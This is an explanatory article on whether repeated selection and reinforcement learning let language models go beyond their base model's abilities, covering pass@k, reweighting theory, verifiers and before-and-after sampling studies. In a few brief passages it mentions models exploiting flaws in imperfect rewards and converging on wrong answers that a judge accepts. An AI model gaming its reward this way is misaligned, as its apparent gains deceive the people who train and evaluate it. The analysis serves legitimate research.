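# Whether repeated training and selection can take AI models beyond their original training data

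## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine these probabilities, so that the training examples become more likely.

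Developers also train models in rounds on the models' own output. In each round, the model produces many answers, some check separates good ones from bad, and further training makes answers like the good ones more likely. The next round starts from the newly trained model. Researchers disagree about whether such rounds can give a model new abilities or only make it show existing ones more often. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues explain that if the rounds add abilities, better ways of exploring are worth the investment, but if they add only reliability, the starting model limits what the rounds can achieve, and the effort should go into its original training and data.

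### From raw text to a fine-tuned model

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning follows, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, people write prompts and good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well.

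The reward may come from a fixed rule, such as a comparison with the known answer, or from a second model that predicts a score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a long solution gets a single number at its end, which makes it hard to tell which step deserved the credit or blame.

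A model's training distribution is the kinds of examples it has trained on and how often each kind occurs. A problem is out-of-distribution if those examples included none of its kind. The base model is the model before the rounds under study, even if it has already been fine-tuned. Zhai and colleagues, for example, started from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Going beyond the base model is therefore different from going beyond the pretraining text, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

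### One turn of a selection loop

Take an invented case. A model can add three-digit numbers, but badly: each attempt has a 5% chance of being right.

1. Generate. The model makes eight attempts at each of 100 sums, 800 in all. For 478 + 356, most attempts forget to carry and end in 724. One carries properly and reaches 834.
2. Score. A verifier, meaning a check from outside the model that marks an output right or wrong, does the addition itself and compares.
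3. Keep. About 40 correct attempts remain. They come from about 34 of the sums, because the chance of at least one success in eight tries is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. The other 66 sums contribute nothing.
4. Train. The model trains on the 40 correct workings, and carrying becomes more likely.
5. Repeat. If accuracy has risen to 20% per attempt, eight tries now produce a correct working for about 83 of the 100 sums.

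This cycle is a selection loop. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran one on addition problems with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt, and almost no longer sums. The plain loop improved it in stages, and the model stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. The plain loop also stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts yield no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for working that led to it, and trained the model on that working with the hint removed. Two-digit accuracy then rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and after 16 rounds accuracy over one to five digits was 89.5%. The loop failed to improve the older GPT-2, which produced too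 few successes to select from.

The hint matters because it gives the model information that a pure selection loop does not. A pure loop returns only text the model wrote, plus the information about which text was right. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) added more than a hint. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short programs and predicted what they would print. An interpreter ran them, and the model trained on the interpreter's output, including for programs it had never predicted correctly. Accuracy on a fresh exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over three rounds. But one round of training the base model on the same quantity of material reached 14.6%, so improvement across rounds need not come from the repetition. Schröder calls the remaining 2.1 points inconclusive.

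Loops differ mostly in the filter. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a strict one. A model makes four attempts to shorten each of 145,000 mathematical proofs, and the Lean compiler, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, rejects the invalid attempts. The model then trains on the shortest valid version if it is at least a fifth shorter than the original. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists softer filters, including agreement with written principles, a majority vote among samples, and the model's own judgement. It warns that a model that both writes and judges may amplify its own biases.

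Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the same cycle. It raises the probability of outputs the verifier accepts and also lowers the probability of those it rejects. Zelikman and colleagues note that their filter approximates the same kind of objective, with rejected outputs counting for zero.

### Four meanings of "beyond"

"Beyond the training distribution" can mean four things, and arguments on this subject often go wrong by sliding from one to another.

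*Harder instances* are longer or more difficult cases of a known task, in which the model has to carry the same procedure further. After Zelikman and colleagues extended training to longer sums, their model solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on.

*New combinations* call for skills that the model learned separately. Zhai and colleagues tested an agent, a model that can use a search tool, on questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director. The agent must find the director first, because the second search needs the name that the first one returned. Each search alone is ordinary. (Whether the pretraining text already contained such chains is another matter, and with a model of this kind nobody can be sure that a combination is new.)

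*Unreached tasks* are those the base model never solves in a stated number of samples. On 100 of these two-search questions, the agent gained 5 through reinforcement learning that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost 1. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, it gained 3 and lost 3. The mathematics result suggests roughly how many problems are gained or lost by chance, and 5 gained against 1 lost is not far above that.

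*New results* are new to the world, such as a proof of an open conjecture. They must also be valuable, because newness alone is easy to achieve. For example, the sum of two random 40-digit numbers is almost certainly a number that nobody has written down. Theorists of creativity draw finer distinctions among kinds of novelty.

A claim that a model has gone beyond its training data may be true in one sense and false in another. The model that learned nine-digit addition went beyond the lengths in its training examples but added nothing to human knowledge. A model might prove a new theorem using a standard technique that the base model would have found in a few hundred samples, so the result would be new even though the base model already had the ability. A model may also start solving a task it had always failed, even though its pretraining text contained many solutions.

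### More frequent, or newly possible

All four depend on the difference between making a behaviour more frequent and making it possible. The obvious way to define this difference is through a model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If training only moves probability around within the support, it makes no new behaviour possible.

This test excludes almost nothing. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash?*, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value. Every finite text that the generation rules permit is therefore in the support from the start, including every permitted correct proof. Some sampling settings give unlikely tokens zero probability, but those zeros come from the settings, not the model. The practical question is whether an output is probable enough for anyone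 to see it.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use "accessible support" to mean the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget. They reserve "creation" for training that changes this set. Within the set, sharpening moves probability onto good outputs that the model could already produce, and elicitation brings out an ability that the model already has, by prompting, sampling or light training.

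The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p per attempt, and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% in one attempt, about 10% in ten, and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in a hundred. In a thousand attempts, success is almost certain. If training raises p to 0.5, the trained model leads by 49 points at k = 1, but the lead is negligible at k = 1,000. Wu and colleagues found this pattern on a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles. The trained model solved 96% of them in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts.

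Two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@100 scores. A pass@1 of 1% over 100 problems might mean that the model always solves one problem and never solves the rest, in which case pass@100 is also 1%. It might also mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every problem, which gives a pass@100 of about 63%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that a higher average score does not show how a model improved.

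Researchers don't know p in practice, so they must estimate from samples. The standard method, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include at least one correct answer. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct out of 200 and k = 100, it is 75%. Using the observed rate of 0.01 as p in the simple formula gives 63%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The standard method assumes that the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that evaluators violate this assumption when they count the test cases of a single program as separate attempts.

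A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples. Without a limit, the boundary would include almost every problem, because almost every output has some positive probability. Zhai and colleagues define their boundary for unlimited samples, but their experiment stops at 64. Failing within the limit is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time, and after 64 straight failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lucky guesses can also make a model look more capable than it is.

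### Sharpening or acquisition

On the sharpening view, training concentrates probability on solutions that the base model could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their RLVR-trained models had higher pass@k than the base models at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. The view is compatible with the gains being useful and with models learning new things by other routes. Yue and colleagues hold that distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, does add new patterns of reasoning. Some statements of the view are stronger than their evidence supports. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes without qualification that reinforcement learning sharpens and does not expand, but it bases this on a test of 30 problems in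 which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem.

The acquisition view holds that rewards let a model learn to do what it could not do before, much as game-playing programs found strategies in Go that no one had shown them. *KARL* (2026), a paper on search agents, argues that sharpening should leave success at large k roughly unchanged, while new ability should raise it at every k. The paper reports gains at every k, including solutions to previously unsolved problems. Sceptics answer that such cases depend on special training designs. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) argues that these designs steer the model towards known kinds of solution, and that the effort needed to find anything new grows exponentially where the base model rarely succeeds.

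Both views can be true of the same training. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then completes the whole task about 6 times in a million, so 100 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. This is sharpening, because the model could already do each step, but a before-and-after test at k = 100 would count the whole task as an acquisition. Zhai and colleagues report something similar. They credit training with new abilities, and they find that it works by reweighting strategies the base model already had.

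Zhang and colleagues call the dispute open. Of the mathematics and code studies they surveyed, about two thirds focus mainly on gains in pass@1, and about one third also report gains in pass@k. They find that pass@k gains appear most reliably when the reward is exact, the task has many checkable steps, and the base model sometimes succeeds but is not already near perfect.

The available kinds of evidence bear on different meanings of "beyond":

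| Kind of evidence | Harder instances | New combinations | Unreached tasks | New results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of selection | Under its assumptions | Under its assumptions | Under its assumptions | No |
| Comparison before and after training, by repeated sampling | If the problems are graded by difficulty | If the problems require new pairings of skills | Yes, for the stated number of samples | No |
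| Experiments that reveal hidden abilities | Can refute a claim | Can refute a claim | Can refute a claim | No |
| Controlled experiments with known starting skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-training loops on harder and harder problems | Yes | Sometimes | Only with heavy sampling of the base model | No |
| Tests of an output's novelty | No | Partly, by tracing its sources | No | As far as the searched record reaches |
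| AI results on open research problems | No | Hard to tell | Only with the base model run on the same problem | Yes |

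## What theory says selection can do to a model's outputs

In the simplest theory of selection, a trainer can set the probability of every possible output directly. The trainer tries to get outputs that earn high rewards, but there is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when training began. Many developers use such a penalty because rewards are imperfect, and a model trained too hard on them may learn to exploit their flaws. This ideal case has an exact solution. Real training differs from it in several ways, and much of the disagreement about selection is about those differences.

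### The ideal solution

Take a single prompt. Let q(y) be the reference model's probability of producing output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. The trainer chooses π to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from q, which is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the price of moving. To find the best π, define a new distribution

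π\*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y)).

Only the second term depends on π. It is β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. The trainer therefore does best by choosing π\*, which makes each output's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

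If a correct output gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct output (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, the factor is e^5, or about 148. A model that was right 1% of the time goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of about 1.5 to 1, which means it is right 60% of the time.

A second round of training changes nothing if the reference stays the same, because the optimum depends only on the reference, the reward and β. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the odds grow by a factor of 148 every round. Some training recipes do something like this. Wu and colleagues tested one of them, ProRL, which periodically resets its reference during long reinforcement-learning runs.

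| Chance of a correct output at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ideal case, three rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one round at a third of that value, so repetition achieves nothing that a single round with a lower β could not. The extreme case is a plain filter. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as reweighting by 1 for outputs that pass and by 0 for the rest. An ideal trainer with a perfect filter would need only one round to make the model always right, provided that the model had some chance of being right at the start.

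Wu and colleagues draw two further consequences for rewards of 1 and 0. First, training multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so the proportions among correct outputs stay the same and selection for correctness alone doesn't favour originality. If 99 of every 100 correct proofs from the base model follow a standard method and one follows an unusual method, the trained model's correct proofs divide in the same way. Second, the chance of a correct answer never falls, so pass@k can't fall for any k.

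"Sharpening" is a slightly misleading name for this process, since reweighting can also make a model less certain. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 10% of the time. Multiplying the odds of a right answer by 9 raises that to 50%, which spreads the model's probability more evenly.

### Zero stays at zero

The last row of the table is the support argument. Reweighting multiplies old probabilities, and zero times any factor is still zero.

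*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's preferences between outputs, amplifies the reasoning patterns already in the base model and creates no new ones. The paper counts a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. The best model that training can reach is a reweighting of the reference model, so it can't have a capacity that the reference model lacked.

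The deduction is valid, but it applies to almost nothing, because language models give every permitted text some probability. By this definition, even a model that picks tokens at random has the capacity to prove every theorem whose proof fits within its length limit.

Lv and colleagues also offer their result as an explanation for Yue and colleagues' finding that trained models' solutions mostly lie within what the base model can produce. But an answer can be missing from Yue and colleagues' finite samples merely because it is rare, and the support argument covers only answers the base model has no chance of producing.

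In the ideal case, repeated selection can make even a very rare output likely. Suppose the only acceptable proof is 500 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The whole proof has a probability of about 1 in 10^23, far too low for anyone to see it. Eleven ideal rounds at β = 0.2 would still raise that probability to about 91%.

### What finite sampling changes

Real training can't count on those eleven rounds, because it can reward only the outputs the model produces. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being correct, a first round of 1,000 samples will contain a correct output only about once in 1,000 tries. Otherwise, the round has no correct output to select, and the rise to 77% doesn't begin. A 95% chance of seeing at least one correct output would take about 3 million samples.

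Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to the reward signal.

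As a rough rule, a loop that draws n samples per problem can start only on problems where the chance of success per sample is not far below 1 in n. This limit is much tighter than the one from the support argument, and unlike that limit, it depends on how many samples are drawn.

Even a very long run of failures doesn't rule out that selection could work. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 0.037%, at 95% confidence. Two ideal rounds of selection at β = 0.2 would raise that rate to 89%. A model can therefore seem unable to solve a problem before training and solve it routinely afterwards, even though training only reweighted outputs it could already produce.

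Finite sampling can also make a model lose solutions, which cannot happen under the ideal formula. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, which the model uses with probabilities of 10% and 0.01%. In 1,000 samples, the first appears about 100 times, while the second has about a 90% chance of not appearing at all. Training then makes the common method more likely, and the rare one may lose probability along with the wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that, at the same sampling budget, more problems went from solved to unsolved after training than the reverse in the models they compared. They leave open which parts of the training caused this.

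### Training on one prompt changes others

The formula also treats each prompt as if it had its own separate probabilities. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to carry digits in 478 + 356 can also make a correct answer to 689 + 254 go from rare to common, even if the second sum never appeared in training and the model never sampled that answer.

How far such effects reach depends on how the model is built. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a toy problem, and a version with three items can be checked by hand. The correct rule sends A to B, B to C and C to A, but the training data show only where A and B go. A learner that can adopt any rule could send C to A, B or C, because all three choices fit the data equally well. If the learner must instead reach its answer by applying one underlying rule four times in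 a row, two of those choices become impossible, because no rule applied four times can produce them and still fit the data. The learner must then send C to A, which is correct, although it has never seen an example that starts from C.

This is ordinary learning from examples, without any selection, and real models are more complicated. But Xue and colleagues report a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained language models on some mathematical topics, tested them on others, and varied the limit on how much working the models could write during training. As the limit rose, accuracy on the trained topics levelled off, while accuracy on the other topics could keep rising. The per-prompt formula doesn't explain this gain, because the models never earned a reward on the other topics. The result doesn't rule out that the base models could already solve those problems with enough attempts.

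Shared parameters can also do harm, because an update that helps with one problem may lower the chance of a correct answer to another. This is a second possible cause of the losses that Wu and colleagues measured. It matters for the support argument because a model's old probability of answering a question doesn't determine its new one, even when nobody could have sampled the answer.

### Why stages matter

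The order of training matters if one skill makes the next easier to find. Suppose a task has five steps, and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. It will complete all five once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a loop that rewards only the finished task would need about 10 million attempts to collect 100 successes.

Suppose instead that the trainer rewards only the first step until its success rate reaches 0.9, then adds the second step, and so on.

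| Stage | Chance that all earlier steps succeed | Chance that the new step succeeds | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 15 |

No stage needs more than about 15 attempts per success. Collecting 100 successes at every stage takes about 6,200 attempts, compared with 10 million without the stages. Once the success rate on the fifth step also reaches 0.9, the model completes the whole task 59% of the time.

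Training in stages helps only because sampling is finite. An ideal trainer could reward only the finished task and still raise its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 97% in three rounds. With stages, each round needs only a modest number of samples and makes new outputs common enough to sample in the next. By stage five the model regularly produces something that the base model would almost never have produced, although no stage required finding an output rarer than about 1 in 15.

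The calculation depends on several assumptions, the first being that something can score a partial task. A reward for the final answer alone can't do this, but Pan and colleagues also describe rewards given at the end of each step. Shorter complete tasks can serve the same purpose. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiment, two-digit sums were a step towards three-digit sums, and no one had to grade half-finished work.

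The second assumption is that earlier skills persist. If each earlier step slipped back from 0.9 to 0.5 while the model trained on the next, the fifth stage would need 160 attempts per success instead of 15. Every step must also be findable by itself. If the third step had a chance of 1 in 1,000,000, the loop would stop there, however well the model did the first two. (Experiments with staged rewards on real models test whether these conditions hold.)

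Selective breeding is an older example of the same arithmetic. For more than a century, plant breeders at the University of Illinois have selected maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, and the lines bred for high values long ago passed the range of the original plants. As a hypothetical example, suppose that oil content depends on 20 genes, each with a favourable variant carried by a fifth of the plants, and that plants inherit the variants independently. Only about one plant in 10^14 would have all 20, so no field would contain one. But plants with more oil tend to have more of the favourable variants, so sowing their seed makes each variant more common. Once each variant is in 90% of the plants, about one plant in eight has all 20.

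This works because oil content gives partial credit for each gene and cross-pollination combines variants from different parents. Language-model training often lacks partial credit, and a selection loop has no step that joins half of one answer to half of another. Any mixing has to happen inside the shared parameters, and theory alone doesn't establish how well that works.

### What a verifier adds

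The reward so far has come from a perfect check. A model can also judge its own outputs, though it is less obvious why that should help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that training on a model's own outputs cannot create information that the model did not already contain. Their explanation is that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. The clues of a sudoku puzzle, for example, fully determine its solution, so the solution adds no information, but finding it takes much more work than checking it. When judging an answer is easier than producing one, a model's judgement can improve its answers without new information.

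Huang and colleagues study the simplest form of self-judgement, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Putting this reward into the formula above raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.2 the power is 6, so if a model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the new probabilities are about 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

That is excellent if the first response is correct, but if the second is correct, accuracy has fallen from 30% to 4%. This kind of selection never changes the order of the responses by probability, so it can't move a good but low-probability answer ahead of more likely ones.

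Selection can still help, because a model that writes one token at a time often misses the complete response to which it assigns the highest probability. Finding that response can be very hard computationally, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. Across a range of models and tasks, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. They also proved that filtering and retraining works if the base model already puts enough probability on good responses, which they call coverage. A reinforcement-learning method that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can work with less coverage, but it is still trained toward the response that the base model rates most probable.

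An outside verifier removes this restriction because its verdict does not depend on the probability the model assigned to the output. It can rank a correct answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 above every wrong answer, provided that the model produces it. If half of a model's answers are correct, each verdict supplies one bit of information. If one in a million is correct, a verdict on a correct answer supplies about 20 bits, but the average verdict supplies only about 0.00002 bits, because nearly all verdicts confirm an expected failure. A verifier therefore adds the most information per check on problems that the model solves about half the time.

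Most practical judges fall between a perfect check and the model's own confidence. Song and colleagues measure a judge's value by the generation-verification gap, which is the change in the model's accuracy when its outputs are reweighted by the judge's scores. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 40 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is therefore 67%, and the gap is 17 points. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, no matter how many answers it rejected.

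Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from several families, usually by having each model write 128 responses per question and judge them itself. With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models had no positive gap in grade-school mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point for models of every size, including one that answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because if a model hasn't learned a fact, checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

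On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters solved 9%, and filtering its own answers nearly tripled its accuracy, adding 17 points. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 2% and gained about nothing from filtering. Checking a sudoku is easy in principle, but the smaller model couldn't do it reliably enough to benefit. It still produced correct solutions, since a 2% success rate gives an average of two or three in every 128 attempts, and a few lines of ordinary code could have picked them out.

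Selection by an imperfect judge also eventually stops improving the model. In the example above, suppose the judge accepts the same wrong answers every time. After one round of ideal training, the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, a third of them wrong, and the next round has nothing to remove. When Song and colleagues repeated the process with real models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Pass@k at large k also fell, and they suggest that the models were converging on wrong answers the judge had accepted. The decline in pass@k disappeared when they used the true answers as the filter instead. But wrong verdicts can't fully explain lost solutions, because the models of Wu and colleagues also lost some when trained on verifiable rewards.

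The quality of the judge also limits how good the outputs can become. *Bootstrapping Language Models*, a tentative forum post, suggests that a model's short stories stop improving once the filter can no longer distinguish the better ones. The reweighting formula implies the same limit, because outputs with equal rewards keep their old proportions. A proof checker can reject every invalid proof, but it gives a dull valid proof the same reward as one that opens a new field. Yang and colleagues add that feedback becomes easier to exploit the less it rests on independent evidence, such as running a program or checking a known answer.

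## Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning by repeated sampling

Real training can make a model's rare solutions common, but it can also make the model lose solutions it had. To find out which happens more, researchers can give the base model and its trained version the same problems, let each try many times, and compare what they solve. Yue and colleagues ran the comparison that most of the later debate refers to. Earlier papers had reported a base model catching up with its trained version, but each covered only one model.

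### The crossover

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama base model with 8 billion. Another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had trained these models with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. The six test sets ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of a 2024 American high-school competition (AIME24). The team made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics questions with pictures.

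Each model tried most problems 128 times and those in the small competition sets 1,024 times, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. A temperature of 0.6 narrowed the sampling by favouring likely tokens more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. A top-p of 0.95 narrowed it further by keeping, at each step, only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. The base models got no worked examples in the prompt, which probably held them back.

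The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models passed them on every mathematics set when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 questions, with 128 attempts per question. Another trained model, Oat-Zero, led its base model by nearly 30 points on AIME24 with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

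The two models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the base model missed. These counts are small. If each of the four AIME24 problems that only the base model solved had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would have favoured the base model one time in 16.

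Yue and colleagues found more convincing evidence by testing the 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but pass@256 on the same problems fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 problems held back from training, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, or by about 43 problems. After 150 steps, that drop was only 0.8 points, and three of the five other algorithms tested produced models that scored slightly above the base model.

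Reduced variety explains part of the loss. When the team raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model did a little better but still fell behind the base model at large k.

### Lucky answers

Lucky guesses are a particular risk on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Lucky guesses could also raise the base model's score more than the trained model's, because the base model's answers vary more.

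Yue and colleagues therefore checked the working behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any working. Among the hardest solved problems that remained, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 (they set aside a seventh as unclear), and the trained model for 4 of 6. The curves still crossed on the filtered set, and also in programming, where an answer must pass a series of tests and a guess almost never does.

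In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) build this check into their metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and valid reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer.) They argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though it rewards only final answers, and that their metric captures this better than ordinary pass@k.

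The stricter metric is closer to what people mean by solving a problem, but it's harder to apply. A simple program can compare an answer with the key, whereas judging reasoning takes a person or another model, and a judge that prefers one model's style would bias the result. If the crossover were mainly due to luck, the base model's rare correct answers should have relied on bad reasoning more often than the trained model's correct answers did. The hand checks found no sign of that, though they covered only a few dozen problems.

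### Whether the base model could have written the same answers

Yue and colleagues make a further claim, that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model was likely to produce. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

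If every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The team picked two AIME24 problems at random, had the base model and the trained model write 16 answers to each, and computed the perplexity of all the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers. The team concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate answers like these itself.

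A solution can have low perplexity under the base model and still contain a token the model would almost never choose, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.8, and one is replaced with a token that has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. The perplexity rises only from 1.25 to 1.27, which would be hard to notice on a plot, but the base model would take that step about once in a million tries. If that step is the key idea of the solution, the base model has no practical chance of reaching the answer, even though its perplexity looks ordinary.

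The low probability of an exact text also doesn't show that the base model can't produce an answer. Even with every token at 0.8, a particular 1,000-token text has a probability of about 1 in 10^97, and nearly any long text is similarly improbable, including the ones the base model has just written. A problem has an enormous number of correct answers that differ in wording and order, and the model succeeds if it produces any of them. Its chance of success is therefore their total probability, which is the p in the formula for pass@k. Repeated sampling estimates that total and the perplexity of 16 answers doesn't, so the perplexity test adds little to the comparison it was meant to support.

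The choice of problems weakens the test further. It used two random problems from AIME24, which the base model could probably already solve. An informative test would need a problem that the trained model solves and the base model never solves, and AIME24 had none in this comparison.

### Which crossovers are statistically real

Pass@k curves are estimates from a limited set of problems, so two models that are equally good at large k will often appear to cross by chance. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that a crossover requires the trained model to be both better at some small k and worse at some larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers and are therefore correlated.

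Yang instead subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's on each problem, averages the differences, and estimates how much the average would change with a different draw of problems. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. Yang treats a crossover as supported only if the whole band is above zero at some small k and below zero at a larger k.

The first test covered nine publicly released trained models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Four of the nine were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74. But only one of the nine models, the Qwen2.5 version with 7 billion parameters, met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a point. Running nine tests makes it more likely that a model will meet the criterion by chance,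 and once Yang corrected for this, none qualified.

These results leave the crossover unproven in most of the nine models, but they don't show that it's absent. For one model with an apparent loss of 0.9 points, Yang calculates that a test of this size would detect a real loss only 21% of the time, and that a reliable test would need 8,000 problems. The three Qwen models from SimpleRL-Zoo had larger apparent losses, between 1.7 and 2.5 points at k = 128, all in the same direction. The test also left out Minerva, where Yue and colleagues reported a gap several times as large. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, May 2026), published before Yang's analysis, treats the narrowing as an established fact about RLVR, which is more than the evidence supports.

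Sampling more attempts per problem only partly reduces the uncertainty, because at large k the result depends on a few problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and a new set of problems would contain different ones. Yang estimates that, under a strict threshold, a test using about a million answers spread over 4,000 problems would detect a particular 1.1-point loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% if the same number of answers were spread over 1,000 problems.

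### How token limits distort the comparison

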